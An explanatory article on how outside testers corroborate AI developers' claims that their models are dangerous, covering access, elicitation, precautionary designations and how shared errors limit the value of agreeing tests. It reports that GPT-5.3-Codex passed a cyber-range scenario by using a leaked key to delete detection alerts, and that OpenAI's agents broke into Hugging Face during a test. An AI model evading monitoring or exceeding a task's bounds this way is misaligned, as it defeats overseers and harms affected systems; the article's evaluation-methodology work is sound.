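# Independent Corroboration of AI Developers' Danger Claims, and How Outside Checks Fail Together

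## Who checks developers' danger claims, and what counts as corroboration

A danger claim is an AI developer's announcement that one of its own models could help people carry out a biological or cyber attack, or could act dangerously without anyone directing it. Government institutes, specialist non-profits, security firms and academics test some of these claims. An outside result corroborates a claim if it makes the claim more likely to be true. Governments and the public depend heavily on these checks because most of the relevant research happens inside the companies.

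One check, from the autumn of 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude models increasingly help it develop newer versions of Claude. This process worries safety researchers because it could push AI development beyond what people can supervise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data that Anthropic supplied, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the gain came from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

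METR's check is consistent with Anthropic's claim. How strongly it corroborates that claim depends on what METR could have got wrong, and on whether Anthropic would have made the same mistake for the same reason.

### The testers and what they receive

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has been building its testing team since November 2023, at first under the name AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after release and can draw on the state's knowledge of national-security threats. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Under that name, it agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a commercial firm that would then run them. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* raises the possibility that a developer could test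 its model once and share the result with a network of national institutes. That would save everyone time, but the institutes would all be relying on the same measurement.

Outside government, METR concentrates on what models can do on their own over long tasks, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Irregular and XBOW are commercial security firms that test how well models can hack. RAND, an American think tank, has studied whether models help people plan biological attacks, and university researchers also run tests. Occasionally, competing developers test each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed.

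Developers give these groups very different levels of access. An academic with no agreement generally has only the released product. Testers with an agreement see more, though often briefly and late. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, they often worked on the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved at one point in its training) shortly before release. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although a voluntary standard that several testers have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported those figures and also cited Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, another testing group, who said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

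Some testers get deeper access. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5, some of its own test results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and let several of them read the model's written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In October 2026 Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. SecureBio, by contrast, was reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needed approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

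OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR and two research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with its researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

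### What the tests measure

Most danger claims about misuse are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the internet or other tools alone. A model that only provides what any search engine would find adds little danger. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes one way to measure uplift, in which half the participants are randomly assigned to use only non-AI sources and the other half use the same sources plus the model.

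Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they measure a proxy for the harmful act, such as a quiz score or a written plan. The right proxy depends on the threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who would do harm, how, and which step stops them now. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the example of an inexperienced attacker. In that case, the test prompts should read like those of an inexperienced person, and testers can take them from recordings of such people at work.

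A test also has to bring out what the model can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation on the tasks used for scoring has the opposite effect, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for each. Released models also have safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring), so a low score may mean only that the model declined to answer. Testers who want to measure the underlying ability therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

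The most common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the text or doesn't. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. Developers publish their own results from all these kinds of tests, and sometimes outsiders' results, in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The cards often give few details of how testers reached the results, which is one reason an outsider may want to repeat the tests.

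### Rerunning, reviewing, and testing another way

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments by function. The Forum is an industry body, and its paper describes what member companies do or consider doing; it does not set a standard. The paper uses "confirmation" to mean examining the developer's own assessment, by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. "Robustness" means testing the developer's claims with methods the outsider chooses. "Supplementation" means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for its internal use.

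Supplementation can improve a developer's evidence, but it does not check that evidence. An outside biologist who helps write the developer's quiz also puts her own blind spots into it. If she later runs a test for another organization, the two results will be less independent than they appear.

An outsider can rerun a developer's test by giving the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring, to the same model or a nearly identical one. This can expose mistakes in the original code, scores that change a lot with small changes in wording, or a biased scoring method. Rerunning a test is harder than it sounds, because the outsider needs the exact prompts and scoring rules, and because models don't give the same answer every time. Matching scores show that the developer's result is reproducible, but they don't show that the test measures danger, since the rerun uses the same questions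 and therefore has the same gaps.

Outsiders usually review an experiment instead of rerunning it when a rerun would cost too much or need equipment they lack. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and retrain, it retrained the model for harmful tasks to find out how dangerous a malicious person could make it. Few outsiders could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. METR has done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

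A reviewer can ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether capture-the-flag tasks measure real attacking skill or a talent for puzzles. Rerunning the test can't settle those questions. But a reviewer who only reads documents sees the test as its designers meant it to work, and will miss faults that appear only when it runs. Reviewers can also face more material than they can analyse themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days in total on site to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to the article, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

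Outside testers can also use their own methods instead of the developer's questions. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, and SecureBio has its own test of practical virology. The Frontier Model Forum holds that confidence rises when several independent parties reach similar conclusions through different methods. That is generally right, but methods may differ only in part. Two testers may write separate tasks but receive the same restricted version of the model for the same four days, and both may then underestimate the model's abilities.

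UK AISI considers the science too young for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. It thinks they can provide a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses and help verify what companies say. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because such tests do not resemble real use.

These reservations weaken claims of safety more than claims of danger. A model that breaks into a simulated network in front of a tester has that ability at least in that setting, while a model that fails might have succeeded with a tester who had better tools. But success in a simulation doesn't show that the model could do the same in the real world, and the difference between the two can be large. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR, in the report that KPBS carried, that it is very difficult to make sure results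 apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Two kinds of independence

When people ask whether a check was independent, they usually mean institutional independence, which depends on who employs and pays the tester. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds two concerns, that a tester may rely on one company's contracts or hope for a later job there. Evidential independence is a separate property, and a tester can have one kind without the other. It means that the tester's errors have different causes from the developer's.

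Suppose a developer claims that its model can talk a beginner through a delicate laboratory procedure, and its evidence is that the model scores 80 on a 100-question quiz. Nobody has noticed that the answer key is too generous. It gives full marks for naming the right chemical even where the model's instructions would ruin the experiment, and a strict key would give the model 40. A government institute that has never taken money from the developer borrows the quiz and its answer key and gets 79. Although the institute is fully independent of the developer as an institution, it has repeated the developer's mistake.

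Now suppose that a team employed by the developer ignores the quiz and instead watches 60 beginners attempt a harmless version of the procedure, half with the model and half with only the internet. This study can go wrong too, because the beginners may be unusually able or 60 may be too few, but the generous answer key cannot affect the result. If the beginners with the model succeed clearly more often, the company's own employees have supported the claim better than the government did. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this by counting internal assessors among those who can bring an independent method, if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests.

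The answer key in the example causes a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks wrong in the same way at the same time. Engineers guard against such failures by not putting both backup generators in one basement, where a single flood would stop both. In AI testing, the shared fault may lie in the tasks, the access, the test environment, the assumptions about the attacker or the interests of a common funder. The fault can arise without dishonesty, and adding more testers who share it does not remove it.

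Institutional ties still matter to the evidence because they can create shared faults. Managers of the team on the developer's payroll could shelve a disappointing study, leaving the public to see only the successes. A developer can also influence outsiders, though more mildly, by choosing what reaches them. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI would select the staff Apollo's assessors could speak to. If those staff all hold the same mistaken belief about a model, the assessors may well adopt it too.

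METR's study of Anthropic does well on institutional independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. Its evidence was less independent, because it included benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of progress that came from Anthropic, and an error in those would mislead both parties. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is less surprising given that both had looked at the same figures. Anthropic also redacted much of the published report. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, but he conceded, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work".

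## State the claim so that an outside test could contradict it

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the company's first to hit "high" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. "High" is the second-highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more careful, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and was treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

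An outside team that found the model well below High would have contradicted Altman but not the system card. Anyone who commissions or judges a check should therefore start by identifying exactly which statement it addresses.

### What a complete claim specifies

To test a danger claim, an outsider needs to know which model version, task, user and baseline it concerns, whether the safeguards were on, and what harm is expected. Headlines omit most of this, and developers' own documents often omit some of it.

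The version can change even during a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates a computer, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3, an older model, on some biology questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Those scores may not apply to the version that customers received.

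The task in the test is usually easier than the task in the claim. OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity includes automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection). GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, but OpenAI acknowledges that the range's networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. It also counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

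OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Seven biosecurity experts who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only ChatGPT agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. Their view supports a claim about trained scientists better than the claim about novices.

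Baselines can also change. In July 2025, OpenAI compared its models' scores on 350 virology questions from SecureBio with an average human score of 40%. In February 2026, it used a median expert score of 22.1% for a set it described in the same words. A model scoring 30% would be below the first baseline and above the second.

Refusals can shift a score considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 48% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. The lower figure is closer to what a user would see, and the higher one is an estimate of what the model knows.

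The harm a developer expects determines which of a tester's successes matter. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant chiefly to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections target extended help that adds to what people can already do without a language model, and exclude single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. A tester who got that formula from Claude would therefore learn nothing about the danger Anthropic had in mind.

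### Four kinds of danger claim

The simplest danger claim is that a model can do a particular harmful thing, and one genuine success confirms it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a success a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider's failure to repeat it is weak evidence against the claim, since weak elicitation could explain the failure. Showing that the success was not what the developer described is stronger evidence.

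One of OpenAI's cyber-range scenarios required the model to learn a network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. GPT-5.3-Codex set off the alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and retrieved the hidden text. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model failed the scenario. The original success arguably supports the claim that the model can get round a network's defences, since real networks leak keys too, but it is irrelevant to the claim that the model can learn detection rules and stay within them.

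Developers also claim that a model is better than earlier or rival ones. To confirm this, an outsider gives both models the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. This kind of claim is easier to check than most, because a fault that affects both models equally, such as overgenerous marking, largely cancels out. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex the most cyber-capable model it had deployed. Irregular, the security firm, ran its own challenges on that model and two predecessors, with these average success rates:

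| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as the new model in every category. That counts against the comparative claim, though not decisively. Irregular ran the older models in its own software and the new one in OpenAI's, so some of the difference may come from the software.

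A claim that a model raises real-world risk is much stronger, because it implies that real attackers can get the model's help despite the safeguards, that the help matters at the step that stops them now, and that no later step would stop them instead. Evidence for it would be that people get further through the whole process with the released model than without it, either in a harmless substitute task or in documented attacks. Evidence against it could be that the safeguards hold, that attackers already have an easier method, or that the main obstacle is a step the model doesn't help with. News reports easily slip into making this kind of claim. Fortune (2025) presented ChatGPT agent as a possible aid to bioweapon development, but Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in the same article that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice.

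Gu was defending a different kind of claim, that the developer "cannot rule out" an ability. Taken literally, this claim is about the developer's evidence. An outsider who demonstrates the ability replaces it with a stronger claim, that the model can do it. Contradicting the developer's claim is much harder, because the outsider has to show that the model lacks the ability.

### Why a null result cannot refute a precaution

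Precautionary designations became routine in 2025. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had concluded its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 protections, but began preparing them anyway. The company then applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether that model required them.

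OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It reasoned that recent improvements in biology each looked minor but could together push a model over the threshold. It then reused the wording almost unchanged for GPT-5. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI took this precaution before it had results from GPT-5.3-Codex to justify it.

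Treating a model as High without proof is reasonable safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But people repeating the claim can easily turn "treated as High" into "is High". One reader commenting on the online post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was puzzled by the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and a company treating it as if it had.

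Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which tests a model's ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model solved none of the challenges. This is the published result most relevant to whether the model can automate whole attacks, but OpenAI could still say that it couldn't rule the ability out, and the result wouldn't contradict that. The challenges might have been harder than the threshold requires, or better tools might have changed the outcome. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

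If skilled testers with full access fail to draw out an ability, that should still lower anyone's estimate that the model has it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities, but they doubt that current testers are. However, a "cannot rule out" claim remains true while any reasonable doubt is left, and the developer decides which doubts are reasonable.

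A precautionary claim becomes testable when the developer says which result would make it withdraw the designation. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model hadn't passed the threshold, but it didn't say what result would lead it to that conclusion.

OpenAI's reasoning on GPT-5.3-Codex is easier for an outsider to contradict. The company used three tests and said that a model had to excel on all three to be rated High, though that alone was not sufficient. An outsider who showed that the model fell short on one test would remove OpenAI's stated reason for the designation. The margin may have been small. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it lacked consistency, which the company measured with CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges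 and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts in 102. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, but if CVE-Bench decided the designation, a rerun could plausibly reverse it.

OpenAI has published numerical thresholds in biology for Critical, its top level. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. A perfect prediction scores 1, the threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. In another, the model ranks how readily bat coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' receptors. The threshold is 0.75, and a helpful-only Astra scored 0.45. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on these figures and calls them preliminary. It published the thresholds for these new tests alongside the scores, so outsiders have to trust that the scores didn't influence the thresholds. For the next model, the thresholds will already be public.

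It also helps to ask what the developer is unsure about. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish and defend their assumptions that they have considered every route to harm, that their proxy tasks are good measures, and that their elicitation was adequate. The proposal concerns claims that a model is safe, but the list works for precautions too. Testers with deeper access might resolve a developer's doubts about elicitation, but they will need a different kind of test if it doubts its proxy tasks.

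### From a headline to testable statements

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and described its results as preliminary. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. By 1 September it believed that Astra did meet it. The precaution had become a claim about what the model can do, so if outside testers fail to find that capability, their results can begin to count against the claim.

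Fortune (2026) covered the September announcement as a release that OpenAI was limiting because of hacking concerns. Behind that headline is a threshold with two alternative conditions. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. Either is enough, so a failure to run a complete attack wouldn't overturn the designation. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mostly concerns the condition about unknown flaws, which breaks down as follows:

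1. Astra can turn known flaws into working attacks. The version in question has Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI grants for defensive security work, and is not the default product. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that Astra had met some of them in training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. So OpenAI assembled 20 newer flaws. An outside team could contradict the statement by collecting its own recent flaws and finding that Astra, with the same access, rarely succeeds.

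2. Astra does this better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Level scores with identical tools and access would contradict this, even if both models were dangerous.

3. Astra can find flaws that nobody has reported, and combine them to take over a computer. OpenAI says Astra did this to a hardened browser, and that it used separate flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The people who maintain the software can check whether the flaws are real and whether someone had already reported them. OpenAI is disclosing to maintainers two unknown flaws that Astra used during the V8 test.

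4. Astra does this without human help. The threshold requires no human intervention, but OpenAI's summary of it says "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for occasional guidance. The announcement doesn't state how much the experts running the browser and operating-system tests helped. Logs showing that they picked out the promising leads would contradict the threshold's wording and leave the summary intact.

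5. Astra can do it in many critical systems. The targets OpenAI describes are a browser, an operating system and V8. An outside team could choose ten other kinds of system in advance, such as databases or industrial controllers, and see how many Astra can break into. OpenAI would need to say beforehand how many successes count as "many".

6. Criminals could do serious damage with the released Astra. Many readers of the headline would assume this, but OpenAI claims the opposite, that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would have to test the safeguards here. If the ordinary product refuses to hack anything, that bears on this statement and says almost nothing about the other five.

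The threshold depends on the fifth statement, but that statement has the least published support. An outside team with only a few days of access would probably learn more by trying a new kind of target than by repeating the browser work.

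## Work out how much a second result adds

If an outside team repeats OpenAI's browser test on Astra and the model breaks in again, OpenAI's claim becomes more likely to be true. A short calculation shows by how much, using illustrative figures because nobody knows the true error rates of these tests.

### Two tests with separate errors

Suppose that 30 out of 100 models have a certain dangerous capability. Before any test, the probability that a given model has it (the prior) is 0.30. The developer's test flags 80% of the models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't, which means it flags 24 of the 30 that have it and 7 of the other 70. Since 24 of the 31 flagged models have the capability, one positive result raises the probability from 0.30 to about 0.77.

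The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that result separately from the prior. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 70 by 8 gives 240 to 70, which is a probability of 0.77 again. Two people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on how strong the evidence from a test is. A sceptic who starts at 0.05 can use the same ratio and will end up at about 0.30.

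An outside team then runs its own test on the same models. The test is as accurate as the developer's, but its errors have entirely different causes. On average, the team flags 80% of the 24 capable models that the developer flagged, or 19.2, and 10% of the developer's 7 false alarms, or 0.7. A model that both tests flag is therefore capable with probability 19.2/19.9, or about 0.96. The two tests' likelihood ratios multiply to give 8 × 8 = 64, which is valid only if their errors are independent.

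### Errors with a common cause

Reliability engineers use a simple method, called the beta-factor, for backup systems that can fail together. They split a component's failure rate into a fraction, beta, for failures that affect all the backups at once, and a remainder for failures that affect only that component. The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this method. For a test, beta is the fraction of its errors that comes from causes it shares with another test.

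If the shared part is 0.5, half of each test's 10% false-alarm rate comes from a common cause, such as an answer key that both teams use. That cause produces a false alarm on both tests for 5% of the models without the capability. Each test also has a separate 5% chance of a false alarm, and these coincide for 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of those models. So both tests raise a false alarm for 5.25% of those models, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

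The tests can also miss capable models for a shared reason. Each test misses 20% of capable models, half of them for that reason, so both miss the same 10%, plus another 1% by coincidence. At least one test's miss therefore affects 29% of capable models (20 + 20 − 11), and both tests detect the remaining 71%. Both wrongly flag 5.25% of models without the capability, so two positives have a likelihood ratio of 71 / 5.25, or about 13.5, and the probability that the model is capable is about 0.85. This method slightly miscounts models affected by both a shared and a separate error, but these are too rare to matter here.

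| Shared part | Likelihood ratio of two positives | Probability after two positives | Highest ratio possible with any number of agreeing testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.96 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.89 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.85 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 0.79 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.77 | 8 |

The last column gives the ceiling on the ratio. With a shared part of 0.9, the common cause makes every tester raise a false alarm for 9% of the models that lack the capability, however many testers there are. The testers can all flag the same model for at most 80% of the capable models, because the developer's test flags only 80%. The ratio therefore can't exceed 80 divided by 9, about 8.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. In general, the ceiling is the ratio for one test divided by the shared part.

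The table also shows that two testers with a shared part of 0.3 provide more evidence than any number of testers with a shared part of 0.5. At a shared part of 0.9, extra testers can slightly weaken the case. Ten positives out of ten give a ratio of about 7, which is lower than the ratio from a single positive. If the capability were real, each tester would have a small separate chance of missing it, so at least one of the ten would quite often disagree. A shared false alarm would more reliably lead all ten to report a positive.

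The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every tester, but a badly written set of tasks might mislead only three out of five. Risk assessors for nuclear plants mostly use more elaborate versions, which estimate separately how often a fault disables two components, three components and so on. For AI tests the extra detail would not help, since even the one number in the beta-factor model is unknown.

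### Two null results

The same calculation applies when the tests find nothing. The developer's test misses 6 of the 30 capable models and correctly clears 63 of the other 70, so the probability that a model it clears is capable is 6/69, or about 0.09. If an outside test with separate errors also clears the model, the probability falls to about 0.02.

If the shared part is 0.3, the probability of danger after two null results is about 0.04, and if it is 0.5, the probability is about 0.05. At 0.9 the probability is still 0.08, so the outside test has contributed almost nothing. Further null results could lower it only to 0.079, because every tester would miss the same 18% of capable models for the same reason. Someone who multiplied the ratios as if the errors were independent would put the probability at 2% when it was 8%.

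An 80% detection rate may also be too high for testers who get only a few days with a restricted model. At 50%, one null result lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.19.

### When separate teams write the same program

Software engineers have long tested whether people who work apart make different mistakes. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control wing flaps on the A310, and Swedish railways used the method for signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. Majority voting greatly improves reliability if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

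*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random cases to enter the experiment. Every program got a different 200, because a shared set could have removed the faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

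Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

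About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. More than one student, for example, had considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned from the same teachers probably don't explain them. They also thought that none of these faults came from an unclear specification. People may tend to go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

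Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students had worked casually, without development standards, that 200 acceptance cases were far too few, and that a stricter UCLA experiment had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA team hadn't reported a statistical test of independence. Counting identical faults can't replace that test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

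The best evidence on their side came from another team, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group produced 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's, ran them on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that engineers might have expected independence because hardware parts fail independently as they physically wear out, but design faults don't arise that way. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods on the same problem, so whether a stricter method reduces shared failures remained open.

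The UCLA figures lend some support to Knight and Leveson's worry that ordinary debugging removes individual slips and leaves the mistakes that people tend to make in common. Before acceptance, the identical pair made up 2 of 82 faults. Testing after acceptance found five more, and again two were identical. These numbers are tiny, but if AI tests behave the same way, careful checking by each tester will reduce the total number of errors and increase the proportion of the remaining errors that testers share.

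Still, the shared part for AI tests can't be taken from this experiment. By Knight and Leveson's counts, when one program failed on an input, any other given program also failed on it just under 2% of the time, about 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%. Joint failures of very reliable programs therefore come almost entirely from shared causes, even though the shared part is small. Two danger tests that each err 10% or 20% of the time would err together fairly often by chance, so a shared part of 2% would hardly change their combined value.

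*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Agents built on 23 models from several companies produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance cases. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of one million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many programs, across different models and languages, made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

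Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. In each of the three languages, 419 was also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, which suggests that the same difficult inputs were responsible. Voting removed most of the separate errors and left the shared ones, roughly as expected from the ceiling in the table. This is somewhat relevant to danger tests because outside reviewers now give part of their analysis to AI agents, and agents from different companies may overlook the same thing.

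### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety of evidence thesis. According to this thesis, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Landes (2021) traces it through John Maynard Keynes, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged it in 2002 and 2003 with a mathematical model in which it sometimes fails.

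In Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Under this model, less varied evidence can be stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tester reports danger 10% of the time regardless of the truth. If two separate testers both report danger, the likelihood ratio is about 28. If one tester reports danger twice, it is about 44. An unreliable tester would report danger twice only 1% of the time, so the repetition is evidence that the tester is reliable.

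Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to the assumption of random answers. He modelled an unreliable source as biased, always erring in the same direction. With the same numbers, a second report of danger from the same biased tester adds no evidence, and the ratio falls to about 5, the same as for one report. Under this model, separate testers give stronger evidence than one tester repeated, as the thesis predicts.

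Claveau's assumption suits many faults in AI tests, such as an overgenerous answer key. But some errors are random because a model's answers vary between attempts, and repeating the test helps with those. Anyone estimating the shared part should therefore ask whether an error would recur on a second run. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise conclude that the value of agreeing results depends on how one models unreliability.

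Claveau still found exceptions to the thesis when sources were partly independent. Making them more independent sometimes weakened the confirmation, but only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that the exceptions disappeared under a better one.

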